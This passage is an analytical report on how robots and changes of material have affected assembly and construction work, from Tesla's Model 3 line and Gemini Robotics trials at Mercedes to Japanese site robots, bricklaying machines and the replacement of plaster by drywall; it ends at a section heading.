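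Tesla later bought the NUMMI factory and repeated part of the experiment there. In early 2018 the company wanted to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week but was making about 2,000. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that a complicated network of conveyor belts that carried parts to the line had not worked and Tesla had removed it. He wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that "humans are underrated". Tesla also built a simpler assembly line, with far more manual work, in a large tent outside the factory.

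At the company's battery factory in Nevada, a robot that laid fibreglass mats on top of battery packs kept failing to pick up the soft mats, which held up production. Musk said that engineers eventually tested whether the mats reduced noise in the car, found no difference, and removed them from the design, so neither a robot nor a person had to do the task.

Tesla made just over 5,000 Model 3s in the last week of June 2018. It had changed many things at once and pushed hard to hit its production target, so the recovery doesn't show how much the removed machines had slowed production. But Tesla kept the robots that welded its car bodies. The machines had trouble mainly with carrying parts from place to place and handling soft materials, which is close to what a study of individual tasks would have predicted.

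*Sorry, Robots* (Assembly Magazine, 2018) reported that people still performed 72% of manufacturing tasks, according to a survey by the consultancy A.T. Kearney and Drishti. Drishti sold software for analysing manual assembly, so it had a reason to emphasise how much manual work remained. The survey also found that almost no factories had good data on what their workers did. This makes the 72% figure rather doubtful and leaves little data for forecasting automation task by task.

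### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its best-known result is a 96% success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), humanoid robots called Apollo 2 picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into designated containers in a proof of concept in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany.

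The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), adds that the robots took the brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them. This step, which factories call kitting, prepares parts for assembly. The reported task did not include fastening a bracket to a car. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the task time or the pace of the line.

In Miller's terms, the robot had to reach, grasp, move, position loosely and release. Only the grasp was difficult, because the brackets lay jumbled in a bin. A typical robot of the early 1980s could not have done this. The new robot needs much less workplace preparation, which could matter to factories that cannot afford fixtures for every part.

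The 96% could be the success rate for each bracket or for each whole container, which affects whether it is good enough. If it is the rate per bracket and a container needs ten brackets, the robot would fill about 66% of containers without an error. Either way, a worker who corrects one failure in 25 might be able to look after several robots, depending on how quickly the failures come and whether the robots detect them.

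heise online's *Humanoid robots* reported that robots from Apptronik, which makes Apollo, had been on trial at Kecskemét and Berlin for about a year when Mercedes-Benz invested in the company. Mercedes-Benz also chose the task. Its production chief, Joerg Burzer, told WardsAuto in *Mercedes Uses AI and Humanoid Robotics in Production Overhaul* that it was important to pick repetitive and hazardous tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence about the average job in final assembly. On the scale in Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, which runs from severe limits in the lab to full commercial use, the trial would count as a pilot at most.

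Results for other tasks varied much more. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that the new model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, up from 0% for its predecessor. It took a hanging cup down and put it on a table 75% of the time, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, up from 0%. The earlier model's scores gave forecasters no basis for expecting closing the lid to improve so much more than sweeping.

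That earlier model, from July 2026, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Screwing in a bulb, O*NET's example of low manual dexterity, is hard for a robot because it has to line up the thread and keep it lined up while turning. Alignment was also the step that worsened most when Miller's subjects lost their sense of touch.

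eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's commentary on the July results, gives a success rate of 89.6% for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper on a different robot. The five-fingered hand managed only 40% when sealing a plastic bag. These are different tasks, so they don't prove that two fingers are better than five, but they recall the wooden splints. A simple, stiff gripper may suit a known part better than a hand that could in principle do much more. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledged that the July robots still had to get faster. The November model is 20 to 30% quicker, but a factory would also want to know how that compares with a person.

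### What happened to assemblers' jobs

American assembly jobs fell sharply after 2000, and most of the fall came within a few years. The figures below are rounded from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbooks. The Bureau has since changed some categories, so the last column is only roughly comparable.

| Type of assembler | 2000 | 2006 | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical, electronic and electromechanical | 450,000 | 270,000 | about 280,000 |
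| Team assemblers | 1,460,000 | 1,270,000 | no longer counted separately |
| All assemblers and fabricators | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 | about 1,900,000 |

Electrical and electronic assembly lost about 40% of its jobs in six years and then roughly held steady. If placement machines had been the main cause, the jobs should have gone earlier, because surface mounting spread in the 1980s and 1990s. The Bureau did expect earlier losses, projecting in 1987 that electrical and electronic assemblers would lose more than half their jobs between 1986 and 2000. No fall close to that size had happened by 2000, even allowing for changes in the category. One nearly as large came soon afterwards, when production was moving abroad and the technology boom had collapsed.

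Trade clearly contributed to the loss of assembly jobs, though nobody has a reliable estimate of its share. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American regions by how much competition their industries faced from Chinese imports. They estimated that this competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007. That estimate covers all of manufacturing and leaves out work that moved to Mexico and other countries. The share was probably higher in electronics assembly, since so much of that industry moved to Asia. Automation, simpler product designs and the slump in orders for telephone equipment after 2000 account for some of the remaining losses, but job counts can't separate their effects.

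Trade and automation also affect each other. When machines do nearly all the work, a company has less reason to move production abroad, because lower wages would save it little. Manual assembly is easier to send abroad. For example, machines place the components on a smartphone's circuit boards, while workers in China, India and Vietnam still do much of the final assembly by hand. A forecaster in 2000 could have correctly predicted that robots would struggle with a phone's flexible cables, but been wrong to tell an American assembler that the job was safe, because the work could still move abroad.

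## Rankings of building-site work made in the 1980s and what was adopted

Most building work has to happen where the building will stand, which keeps site jobs from moving abroad. It also makes them hard to automate, because painters and bricklayers move around the building, whereas a car body travels to the robot that welds it. In the 1980s, several groups of construction engineers tried to work out which site work robots could do first. They ranked processes, such as painting or placing beams, instead of trades. Their rankings are now about forty years old, so builders have had plenty of time to buy robots for this work.

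### Surfaces first, separate objects last

Warszawski had very little evidence to work from when he wrote *Application of Robotics to Building Construction* in 1984. By his account, American construction used no robots at the time. He examined how builders make each part of a building and reduced the work to ten basic activities, each of which one robot could do with one kind of tool and one mode of operation. Bricklaying, for example, takes three steps: spreading mortar, laying bricks and smoothing the joints.

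In *Constraints on the Development of Robots for Construction*, Sangrey and Warszawski list the ten activities and sort building work into three groups. They rank the groups but not the individual activities. The table matches activities to groups using the paper's examples, and leaves out concrete casting, which doesn't clearly belong to any group.

| Suitability for robots | Activities | Examples |
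|---|---|---|
| Most suitable | Finishing, coating | Trowelling, grinding, painting, plastering |
| Less suitable | Connecting, jointing, covering | Bolting, welding, sealing joints, unrolling carpet |
| Least suitable | Positioning, attaching, building, inlaying | Placing steel beams, partition boards, bricks, tiles |

A robot spraying a wall must keep its nozzle moving at a steady distance from the surface, and an error of a few millimetres rarely matters. Bolting and welding require the tool to reach particular points or lines, so the building must be very accurate or the robot needs sensors. A robot placing a beam must also pick it up, turn it the right way, set it down precisely and often hold it until something else supports it.

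Sangrey and Warszawski thought robots could already treat surfaces "without any difficulty", but they expected the largest economic gains from a harder task, handling and assembling components. They proposed that factories join planks, boards, tiles and bricks into the largest possible panels, so that a site robot would have fewer objects to place.

Warszawski estimated that a robot working 1,500 hours a year for five years, or about 29 hours a week, would be worth about $250,000 to its user. If it worked 500 hours a year and its running costs fell in proportion, it would be worth about $83,000. He warned that robots used much less would struggle to compete with ordinary methods.

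Kangari and Halpin (1988), in *Automation and Robotics in Construction*, started with contractors in Atlanta and Washington, who helped choose processes for further study. The wider project scored 33 processes on need, technology and economics. Signs of need included danger, repetition, heavy use of labour and a shrinking supply of skilled workers. The technology score covered sensors, control software, control hardware, material supply and the tool at the end of the robot's arm. The economics score covered productivity, quality and savings in skilled labour.

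The processes with high technology rankings included sandblasting, finishing concrete, spraying concrete and bush-hammering, which roughens a concrete surface. Plumbing and erecting precast concrete ranked low. The order matches Warszawski's, but both teams were judging much the same industrial robots, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Kangari and Halpin also thought it improbable that robots able to sense and correct their own work without human help would operate on building sites within 15 years. The forecast seems to have been right. In 2003, when that period ended, Taylor, Wamuziri and Smith concluded in *Automated construction in Japan* that sites would have to become much more structured before robots could really take over.

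### A different order when money comes first

*High Payoff Areas for Automation Applications* (Tucker, 1988) ranked construction work by how much automation might save. Tucker directed the Construction Industry Institute, which brings together American building owners, contractors and universities. He divided a project into 17 areas and multiplied each area's share of the cost by a rating of how inefficient the work was. The structure had the highest potential in ordinary buildings, while piping, electrical work and the installation of mechanical equipment ranked high in refineries and chemical plants. He also proposed rating six functions in each area, from moving materials to inspecting quality, which gave 102 combinations for each type of project.

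The Construction Industry Institute's *Needs Assessment for Construction Automation* (1991) identified promising tasks in structural steel erection, electrical work and piping. Most of this work consists of positioning and joining separate objects, which the other engineers had ranked last. The two rankings are compatible because the engineers considered what robots could do, whereas the *Needs Assessment* considered what would be worth automating. In Tucker's figures, coatings and painting made up 2% of the cost of a building and the structure 27%. A robot that eliminated the entire cost of coatings and painting would therefore save 2% of the building's cost, while a machine that cut the cost of the structure by a tenth would save 2.7%.

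Site staff had other priorities again. Bashford, Askew and colleagues (1992), in *Initial Task Selection for Detailed Robotic Evaluation*, surveyed employees of the British contractor Tarmac over three rounds. Building staff ended with this order of preference:

1. making reinforcement cages (the steel frames inside concrete)
2. keeping track of stock on site
3. finishing concrete floors
4. installing heating and ventilation
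5. placing concrete

Sprayed fire protection, a surface job, came second in the middle round but dropped out of the top five after participants read one another's comments. Stock control was not among Warszawski's activities. The same staff blamed delays mainly on poor design coordination and problems with drawings, which none of the robots on the list would fix.

### Dividing one task between a person and a machine

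In *Task Identification for Construction Automation* (1989), Demsetz reviewed five studies, including Warszawski's, Kangari and Halpin's, and the Institute's, which had just begun. She found that the completed studies generally agreed about surfaces and separate objects. But she objected that nearly all of them started with a fixed idea of what a robot was, and that they concentrated on machines that would replace a worker completely.

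She used drilling a hole to show how much this left out. With a hammer and punch, a person supplies all the force and guides the tool. A power drill supplies the turning force, but the person still holds and aims it. A drill with a magnetic base also supports itself and keeps the bit moving in a straight line. A computer-controlled milling machine does everything once someone has loaded the material, and in some factories machines do the loading too. All these tools were in use at the same time because each suited different work, and asking only whether a robot can drill holes misses most of them.

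Demsetz proposed choosing tasks by their potential gains in labour, speed, quality and safety, and only then looking for a machine. A team that included an experienced worker from each trade would sketch several ways to share the task. She acknowledged that this takes a lot of effort. The method is better suited to inventing machines than to forecasting their adoption, because it doesn't predict which ones firms will buy.

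She had already helped try the approach on a partition wall. In *Design Methodology for Automated Construction Machines*, Slocum, Demsetz and colleagues (1987) split the job into marking the wall's position, fixing steel track to the floor and ceiling, inserting upright studs, hanging plasterboard and finishing the joints. They built prototype machines for the track and the studs, with an operator to restock them and clear obstacles. They left the marking to people, who would set up a laser for the machines to follow. They built no machine to hang the plasterboard because it would need restocking about every 15 metres.

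### Nine levels, from an industry to a cell

In *Design-Fabrication Interface*, Everett (1993) asked how finely engineers should divide construction work before trying to automate it. His taxonomy has nine levels, each about ten times as detailed as the one above.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Industry | Construction |
| 2. Sector | Building, heavy construction |
| 3. Project | An office building |
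| 4. Division | Concrete work, electrical work |
| 5. Activity | Installing a partition wall |
| 6. Basic task | Connect, measure |
| 7. Elemental motion | Reach, grasp |
| 8. Orthopaedics | Muscle, joint |
| 9. Cell | Muscle fibre, nerve |

Everett thought eleven basic tasks covered all work on a site: connect, cover, dig, finish, inspect, measure, place, plan, position, spray and spread. The motions within these tasks vary. A mason who lays a hundred blocks does the same basic tasks each time but stands, bends and reaches differently, so there is no fixed sequence of motions like those Miller timed at a bench.

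A machine on a building site lacks instructions for anything above the level of a basic task. An architect specifies where a block wall should go, and the mason decides which block to lay first and how often to check that the wall is straight. In a factory, engineers plan the work down to single motions, so they can give a robot all the instructions it needs. Everett thought the machines of his day could connect, finish, position and spray, but had trouble inspecting, measuring and planning. Almost every activity on a site includes some of these harder tasks, so the successful machines did one basic task while a person decided where to start and stop.

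In *Automation and Robotics Opportunities*, Everett and Slocum (1994) concluded that construction should be automated at the level of the basic task. They expected machines to keep doing the physical tasks while a skilled worker handled the information, until the industry designed buildings and building methods together.

Basic tasks describe existing equipment well, since an excavator digs and a crane positions. They are less useful for forecasting because a single task such as "connect" covers bolting a beam, welding a column and tying two steel bars, which need different machines. Everett's list seems to contradict the earlier rankings, which put positioning last, because he counted cranes with drivers while the earlier rankings were about robots. Dividing the work more finely would not settle this disagreement, which is about what counts as automation.

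### Japan's site robots

Japan provided a large-scale test of the rankings. Its big contractors did their own research and worried about a shortage of workers. According to Potter (2021), in *Japan's Skyscraper Factories*, the first construction robot was the SSR-1 of 1983, which sprayed fireproofing. Starting with a sprayer was in line with the rankings. Potter also reports that Japanese firms had developed over 100 types of single-task robot by the 1990s.

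Few of the robots were widely adopted. *One decade of robotics in construction* describes almost all of the world's hundred or so types as prototypes or machines on trial. In *Study on Development and Utilization of Construction Robots* (1996), Kameda, Suzuki and colleagues classed 12 of about 100 publicly announced robots as successes because they were in relatively wide use.

Judging by their names, three of the twelve treated surfaces by levelling floors, finishing floors or painting exterior walls. One distributed wet concrete and one welded columns. The other seven moved, lifted or placed solid objects such as stones, tiles and precast panels, or helped a crane to do so. No one would have expected this mix from the rankings. But the list doesn't give the number of machines of each type or the number of similar robots that had failed, so it can't prove that handling robots had a higher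 success rate. Some of the seven, such as a remotely controlled shackle and a lightweight manipulator for interior work, also look more like tools for workers than replacements for them, which supports Demsetz's objection.

Kameda and colleagues surveyed 85 people at contractors and manufacturers about these robots. Of these, 62% were mostly satisfied with the robot they had developed, but 53% were not satisfied with how much it was used. The most common reasons were that it saved too little money (27%) and that it suited only large buildings (21%). Others mentioned the time needed to prepare a site for it. The respondents had developed the twelve most successful robots, so developers of the other 90 or so would probably have been less satisfied. Warszawski's assumption of 1,500 hours a year now looks like the weakest in his estimate.

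### Factories on top of skyscrapers

Contractors then tried to adapt the site to the robots. From the mid-1980s they developed systems that enclosed the top of a high-rise building in a temporary factory. *Integrated Automated/Robotic On-site Factories* describes the main idea as linking single-purpose robots into a network in a structured setting. In Shimizu's SMART system, first used on a bank building in 1991, automatic hoists lifted beams, floor slabs and wall panels into place and robots welded the steel. When a floor was complete, jacks raised the whole factory and work began on the next floor.

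Potter found records of at least 60 uses of such systems, which reduced labour by 20 to 70%, depending on the task. Machines could therefore place beams and panels, the work at the bottom of the technical rankings, once architects had designed the building for the machines.

The systems failed because they cost too much. Setting up the factory usually took a month and sometimes three. Shimizu reported a 15% shorter construction period on a large enough building, but another system saved no time on an eight-storey building. Kajima calculated that its system would pay for itself after about eight buildings, which would take at least 20 years. By 2021 Potter could find no sign that any of the 1990s systems was still in use, though Shimizu was developing a successor.

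### Bricklaying since 1967

Inventors have tried to mechanise bricklaying for more than a century, with modest results. A British newsreel of 1967 showed the Motor Mason, a machine that laid bricks along a straight wall. It did not spread to ordinary sites.

The American company Construction Robotics introduced SAM (Semi-Automated Mason) in the 2010s. Its arm butters each brick with mortar and sets it in the wall, while a mason tools the joints and builds the corners. In Warszawski's terms, the machine does two of the three activities in bricklaying. The company said SAM could lay up to 3,000 bricks a day, compared with around 500 for a mason. People have to keep the machine supplied with mortar and bricks, and 3,000 bricks weigh six tonnes at about two kilograms each. The company also sells an arm that carries the weight of a heavy block while the mason guides it into place. This arm is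 much closer to what Demsetz had in mind.

Hadrian X, from the Australian company FBR, changes the materials as well. A long boom on a truck lays large blocks with adhesive instead of mortar, and a tracking system corrects for the boom's movement. In a 2018 test, it built the walls of a three-bedroom house in under three days. Larger blocks reduce the number of objects to place, as Sangrey and Warszawski had advised. But Hadrian X had built only a small number of houses by 2025, so the low ranking for bricklaying has remained accurate for more than forty years.

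### Floors, layout, drilling and reinforcement

Machines finish many large concrete floors, but a person usually drives them. Workers walk behind power trowels or ride on them. Since the 1980s contractors have also used laser screeds, which level wet concrete with a blade whose height a laser controls. The machine does the measuring and supplies much of the force, and the driver decides where to work. Counting only autonomous floor robots would greatly understate how much the work has changed.

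Automation has gone further in layout marking. Before putting up partitions, workers need the position of each wall marked on the floor. Small wheeled robots now print these lines from the digital design, while a surveying instrument on a tripod tracks the robots' position. Slocum and colleagues had written that people would have to do this task "at present", and Everett put measuring among the tasks that were hard for machines. Both also identified what would change this. Slocum and colleagues concluded that automated surveying was the main problem shared by most construction machines, and Everett hoped that the computer holding the design might one day control the machine.

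Robots for overhead drilling use the same kind of information. An operator moves the robot roughly into place, and it finds the exact points and drills holes in the ceiling for pipes and cable trays. This spares workers hours of holding a drill overhead. Splitting the work between operator and robot is also another way of dividing the job that Demsetz used as her example.

*Automation needs determination using AHP approach* includes a breakdown by Tucker and Peterson that divides the making of reinforcement into bending, positioning and tying. Many workers now tie bars with a battery-powered gun. On some bridge decks, after people have laid most or all of the bars, a robot on a gantry finds the crossings with a camera and ties them. A forecast for "reinforcement work" as a whole would not show this difference between tying and positioning.

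It is harder to establish how much of each trade's work these machines do. Makers tend to publish the floor area marked or the number of ties made, which can't be converted to a share without a total for the industry. In CRETech's *Japan wants robots to help build its skyscrapers*, a Shimizu representative expected the company's new robots to save about 1% of the labour on a typical high-rise and called even 10% a difficult challenge. That estimate predates the robots' planned use on a site in Osaka, so later machines may do better. Miyaguchi describes newer robots at the contractor Takenaka for transport, cleaning and floor marking, jobs that make up a small part of what building workers do.

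The table compares the forecasts with this record. The last column is a judgement, since the evidence on use is mostly qualitative.

| Work | Earlier expectation for robots | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing concrete floors | Among the easiest | Some robots in Japan, but mostly machines with a driver | Right about machines, too optimistic about robots |
| Painting and spraying | Among the easiest | Early robots, but people still hold most spray guns | Too optimistic |
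| Tying reinforcement | Moderately hard, like other connecting work | Hand-held guns are common and robots work on some bridge decks | Roughly right |
| Placing beams and panels | Among the hardest | Automated sites in the 1990s, then back to cranes with drivers | Right about use, too pessimistic about feasibility |
| Laying bricks | Among the hardest | A few machines | Right so far |
| Marking out floors | Best left to people | Robots in commercial use | Wrong |
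| Overhead drilling | No separate rank | Robots in commercial use on some projects | No clear forecast to score |

### Why easy surfaces did not bring many robots

The rankings did better at the bottom than at the top. A robot can paint a flat wall, but a building has many walls, and someone has to move the robot between them. The break-even calculation for batches of welded frames also works here, with the size of the wall in place of the number of parts. If a painter covers *p* square metres an hour, a robot with an operator covers *r*, and moving and setting up the robot takes *S* hours for each work area, the robot saves labour only on areas larger than

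*A* = *S* / (1/*p* − 1/*r*).

In an invented example, a painter covers 20 square metres an hour, a robot covers 60, and setting up the robot takes half an hour. The robot saves labour only on areas larger than 15 square metres. If set-up takes two hours, that threshold rises to 60 square metres, which rules out most bedrooms. This helps to explain why developers complained that their robots suited only large buildings.

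Supplying material is less of a problem for surface work than for assembly. Kangari and Halpin pointed out that a machine that roughens concrete passes over its material, and that paint or wet concrete can flow through a hose. But a bricklaying robot stands idle unless bricks arrive as fast as it can lay them. The rankings took this into account, which is probably one reason they were right about bricklaying.

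Small dimensional errors also add up. If each of *n* parts in a row has a typical error of *t*, and the errors are random and independent, the typical error at the end of the row is √*n* × *t*. With 25 blocks and 2 mm each, that is 10 mm. If every error is in the same direction, the total is 50 mm. Errors in angle are worse, since a pipe that leaves a bend one degree off is about 10 cm out of place after six metres. Workers deal with this by trimming parts or inserting shims, which are thin packing pieces. A robot that relies on the drawing will try to put a window where the drawing shows the opening, even if the opening was built somewhere else. Kangari and Halpin quote Kenneth Reinschmidt, of the engineering company Stone and Webster, who thought that measuring what workers had already built could solve this problem, because the next part could then be adjusted to fit.

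A score for a task such as painting, however detailed, leaves out the other trades working in the same space. Contractors gave Slocum and colleagues conflicting answers about whether ducts and pipes went in before or after partition frames, so the team designed its machines for sites where the frames came first. Potter found that Japanese robots held up other workers because the robots needed to work without interruption and safety rules kept people at a distance. Even when a robot finished its task sooner, the next trade often wasn't ready to start. Shimizu expected a lack of clear regulations to limit autonomous machines to nights and weekends.

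Layout robots avoid most of these problems. They are small enough for a person to carry, they need little more than ink, and they usually work before partitions and equipment fill the floor. Because they measure each position from fixed reference points, an error in one line doesn't shift the next. Drilling robots also position their work accurately, but they are heavier, and ducts that another trade has already hung can keep them from reaching the ceiling.

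## Plastering: work removed by a change of material

Engineers in the 1980s considered surface work such as plastering the easiest for robots, but by then builders had already replaced most interior plastering in new American houses with gypsum board. Gypsum board, also called drywall or plasterboard, is a factory-made sheet of gypsum between two layers of paper. Gypsum suits walls because it is smooth and cheap, and its chemically bound water boils off in a fire, which slows the heating. The switch changed most of the work even though the ingredient stayed much the same, since plasterers had already been spreading gypsum on walls by hand.

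### Three coats and several days

In a timber-framed house, plaster needs a base, called lath, to hold it up. From the mid-nineteenth century, workers nailed thin strips of pine across the studs, leaving gaps between the strips. The Wisconsin Historical Society describes the three coats used in the best work of the period. The plasterer trowelled on a scratch coat three eighths of an inch (10 mm) thick, and some of it oozed through the gaps and hardened into "keys" that held the plaster in place. The plasterer raked this coat so that the next would grip, then added an equally thick brown coat to flatten the wall and a finish coat an eighth of an inch (3 mm) thick.

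Each square metre took more than 30 kilograms of plaster, which helpers had to mix and carry. Gypsum plaster normally sets in 20 to 30 minutes, according to Old House Online, and too much retarder, used to slow the setting, leaves the surface soft and powdery. The plasterer therefore had to flatten a large area quickly and then stop for the day. In JLC's *Repairing Plaster Walls in a Historic Home*, the crew applied the brown coat a day after the scratch coat and waited another two or three days before the finish coat.

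Builders first used board in houses as a base for plaster. The trade magazine Walls & Ceilings dates Sackett Board, plaster of Paris between layers of felt paper, to 1888. Its edges crumbled and its paper made a poor wall surface, but it held plaster well and replaced wooden strips as the base in many areas. Later gypsum lath also reduced the number of plaster coats from three to two. The boards that eventually replaced plaster had the same core as gypsum lath and differed mainly in their paper.

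### From nine houses in ten to one in five

Murphy (1958), in *New Housing and Its Materials, 1940-56*, compiled government surveys of new one-family houses. The table adds an estimate for 1962.

| Year | Plaster | Dry wall | Houses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 90% | 10% | With federally insured mortgages |
| 1950 | 50% | 50% | With federally insured mortgages |
| 1956 | 44% | 55% | All new one-family houses outside farms |
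| 1962 | about 19% | about 81% | Approved for federally backed mortgages |

The 1962 estimate comes from construction costs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and Material Requirements for Construction of Private Single-family Houses* (1972). Houses with plaster cost $16,682 on average, houses with drywall $14,099, and all houses $14,585. If every house had one or the other, these averages imply that about 19% had plaster.

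The change from plaster to dry wall seems to have slowed after 1950, but part of the slowdown may come from the surveys. The 1956 figures include houses without federal insurance, and by then builders were putting up larger and more expensive houses, which were more likely to have plaster. In 1956, 5% of houses under $7,000 had plaster, compared with 62% of those at $20,000 or more. Gypsum board stayed at 48% between 1950 and 1956, and the small rise in dry wall came entirely from other kinds of board.

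People in the trade remember the change as starting later than the figures show. Fowler, in *Yesterday, Today and Tomorrow*, describes wood lath as the main base for plaster throughout the 1930s and 1940s, but by 1940 gypsum lath was already in 56% of new houses and wood or metal lath in only 34%. According to Walls & Ceilings, 80 to 90% of buildings had plaster in the middle of the century. That is much higher than Murphy's figure for houses, perhaps because offices and apartment blocks changed later. Drywall eventually took more than 90% of the market for interior wall finishes, according to BuildingGreen.

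Murphy attributed much of the change in building methods to the Second World War. Shortages of housing, materials and labour forced builders to give up customary practices, and the government carried most of the risk of trying new ones. After the war, builders continued to use many of the time-saving methods in cheap private housing. Walls & Ceilings' *When drywall appeared on the market* reports that plasterers spent money on marketing but failed to win back customers.

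### How much labour the board saved

The Bureau measured site labour for whole houses, which gives only a rough idea of the labour spent on walls. In 1962 plastered houses took 107 hours per 100 square feet of floor and dry-walled houses took 80. In 1969 plastered houses took less labour than dry-walled ones, at 77 hours compared with 82.

Plaster alone cannot explain the 27-hour gap in 1962. Plasterers and lathers worked 2% of all site hours, or about 1.7 hours per 100 square feet. If they worked only in the 19% of houses with plaster, they spent about 9 hours per 100 square feet there. Adding a full-time helper for each of them raises that to 18, and the time needed to hang and finish drywall in the other houses offsets part of it. Other differences between the houses, such as their location, must explain a good part of the gap.

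The saving in wages is clearer, because plasterers earned $5.02 an hour in 1969, the most of any trade in the survey and 22% more than carpenters. Skilled workers' share of site hours in house building fell from 76.7% in 1947 to 68.8% in 1969. The Bureau attributed this largely to prefabricated materials that took less skill to install. It also noted that gypsum products moved some jobs from the site to the factory.

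| Part of the job | Strip lath and plaster | Gypsum board | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nail up strips | Cut, lift and fasten boards | New task (hanging) |
| Body of the wall | Mix, carry and trowel two thick coats | A factory forms the core and covers it with paper | Moved to the factory |
| Grip | Press plaster through the gaps and scratch the first coat | Nothing | Vanished |
| Final surface | Trowel a thin coat over the whole wall | Tape and fill joints, cover fasteners, sand | New tasks (taping and sanding) |

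Drywall still requires wet work and waiting. Joint compound, the paste that fills the seams, shrinks as it dries, so finishers apply it in several coats. A co-founder of the robot maker Canvas wrote in Walls & Ceilings that finishing typically takes five to seven days, and that 20,000 square feet of wall requires about 100,000 square feet of work because workers go over the same surface repeatedly. He was selling a way to shorten this process, but finishers do have to apply repeated coats.

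### Plasterers and drywall workers in the statistics

Plasterers could have had more work in 1950 than in 1940, even though plaster's share of new houses had fallen from 90% to 50%. A 1.8-fold rise in housebuilding would have offset that fall, and American housing starts more than doubled, from about 600,000 to 1.4 million. The new houses were smaller, which would have offset much of the gain in work. Even so, someone who judged the trade's future by the number of plasterers at work in 1950 could easily have missed the move away from plaster.

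By 1969 plastering contractors' share of site hours had fallen to 1.4%, from 2.6% seven years earlier, while wallboard contractors had 4.0%. The Bureau estimated that building single-family houses provided the equivalent of 450,000 full-time site jobs, so these shares represent about 6,300 jobs with plastering contractors and 18,000 with wallboard contractors.

The 1969 list of occupations had no separate category for drywall workers. Wallboard contractors supplied 4.0% of the hours, but "other skilled trade" accounted for only 3.3%, so the Bureau must have counted some of their workers as carpenters, painters, labourers or helpers. The list would therefore have shown plastering shrinking but not the trade that was replacing it.

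Plasterers also did better than plastering contractors. Together with lathers, they worked 1.7% of site hours in 1969, only slightly less than the 2.0% in 1962. The 1969 share was larger than the plastering contractors' share, so some of them must have worked for other firms. Many of them probably worked on stucco, an exterior plaster, since concrete and stucco contractors increased their share of hours from 4.2% to 7.2%.

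Official figures now combine plasterers with stucco masons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2008 handbook put their number at about 61,000 in 2006, compared with about 240,000 drywall installers, ceiling tile installers and tapers. The Bureau's *Plasterers and Stucco Masons* counted 27,900 in 2010, after the housing crash, and projected 17% growth over the decade. The careers site Firsthand gives about 27,360 for around 2019, though its count may leave out some self-employed workers. These figures include outdoor work, so they don't show how much interior plastering is left. The number fell by more than half after 2006 because building collapsed, long after drywall had largely replaced plaster.

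### Machines for plaster

Plasterers also had machines. *Celebrating 100 years*, a history of the contractors' association, reports that the Plastering Development Corporation mechanised the finish coat in the late 1950s. The company then applied a thin-coat plaster in the 28 sixteen-storey buildings of Chicago's Robert Taylor Homes, built from 1959 to 1962. This helped plasterers compete with drywall on large projects but did not bring plaster back to ordinary houses.

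Modern plaster pumps mix dry powder with water and spray the plaster onto the wall through a hose. A pump that delivers 20 litres a minute can supply a 10-millimetre coat for 120 square metres in an hour. A small crew could not keep up with that rate, because people still have to level the plaster with a long straightedge, work it into corners and smooth it as it stiffens. The pump already removes most of the mixing, carrying and throwing, so a faster one would save little more work. Some manufacturers also sell machines that climb a vertical rail and press mortar against the wall, but someone has to feed them, move them after every strip and finish the edges by hand.

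### Machines for drywall

Drywall finishers have long had mechanical tapers, which lay tape and compound in one pass, as well as boxes that spread compound over joints and powered sanders with vacuum hoses. A skilled person guides each of these tools.

Canvas, a San Francisco company, automated more of the job with a robotic arm on a mobile base. In a 2024 release, Canvas said that its new model, which a worker operates, sprays on all the joint compound and removes 70% of repetitive motions. Mobility Engineering's *Drywall Finishing Robots Accelerate Construction Schedules* (2025) reports that the system shortens spraying and sanding to about two days, down from five to seven. Much of the original time is drying, so we can't tell from the shorter schedule how many working hours the machine saves.

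The first version of Canvas's robot was 15.5 feet (4.7 m) tall, which limited its use. The 2024 model is 30 inches (76 cm) wide, and Canvas told The Robot Report that customers could now use the robot on all their walls instead of just some. This fits Thibault's (2026) broader observation, in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, that small, adaptable machines for repetitive tasks have had the most success on building sites.

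Robots still finish very little drywall. By Canvas's own count, its robots had finished close to a million square feet around the time the equipment maker JLG bought the technology in 2025, according to the website YesPress. American builders use more than 20 billion square feet of gypsum board a year. Walls & Ceilings reports that the robots spray 2,000 square feet a day on some projects, with a finish good enough for most painted walls. At that rate, one machine would take 500 days to finish a million square feet.

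A newer robot, Origin's OG-1, applies compound, sands and primes. *This Robot Finishes Drywall 3X Faster Than Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) reports its maker's claim that it works at three times the speed of a human crew over a full shift, including set-up and maintenance. A crew member operates and supplies it. The labour saved depends on the size of the crew it replaces. If one operator with a robot does the work of three two-person crews, labour per wall falls by five sixths, but if each crew is a single finisher, it falls by two thirds.

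Neither saving applies to the whole wall, because people still cut the boards, lift them and screw them to the frame. If finishing took half the hours (a plausible share, but invented for illustration), cutting finishing labour by two thirds would save one third of the total. Robots for hanging board are at an earlier stage. ShieldBot's *Solutions for a Variety of Buildings* describes a European project, begun in November 2025, to develop a robot that lifts and fixes panels. It lists heavy lifting, injuries and misaligned boards as the problems with manual installation.

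Another change of material could make these robots more useful or unnecessary. The board maker USG is working with Canvas to combine its materials with Canvas's robot, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Construction robotics startup Canvas partners with USG to ‘transform drywall industry’*. A compound that needed only one coat would eliminate many passes, whether a worker or a robot applied it.

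### Why wet plaster survived elsewhere

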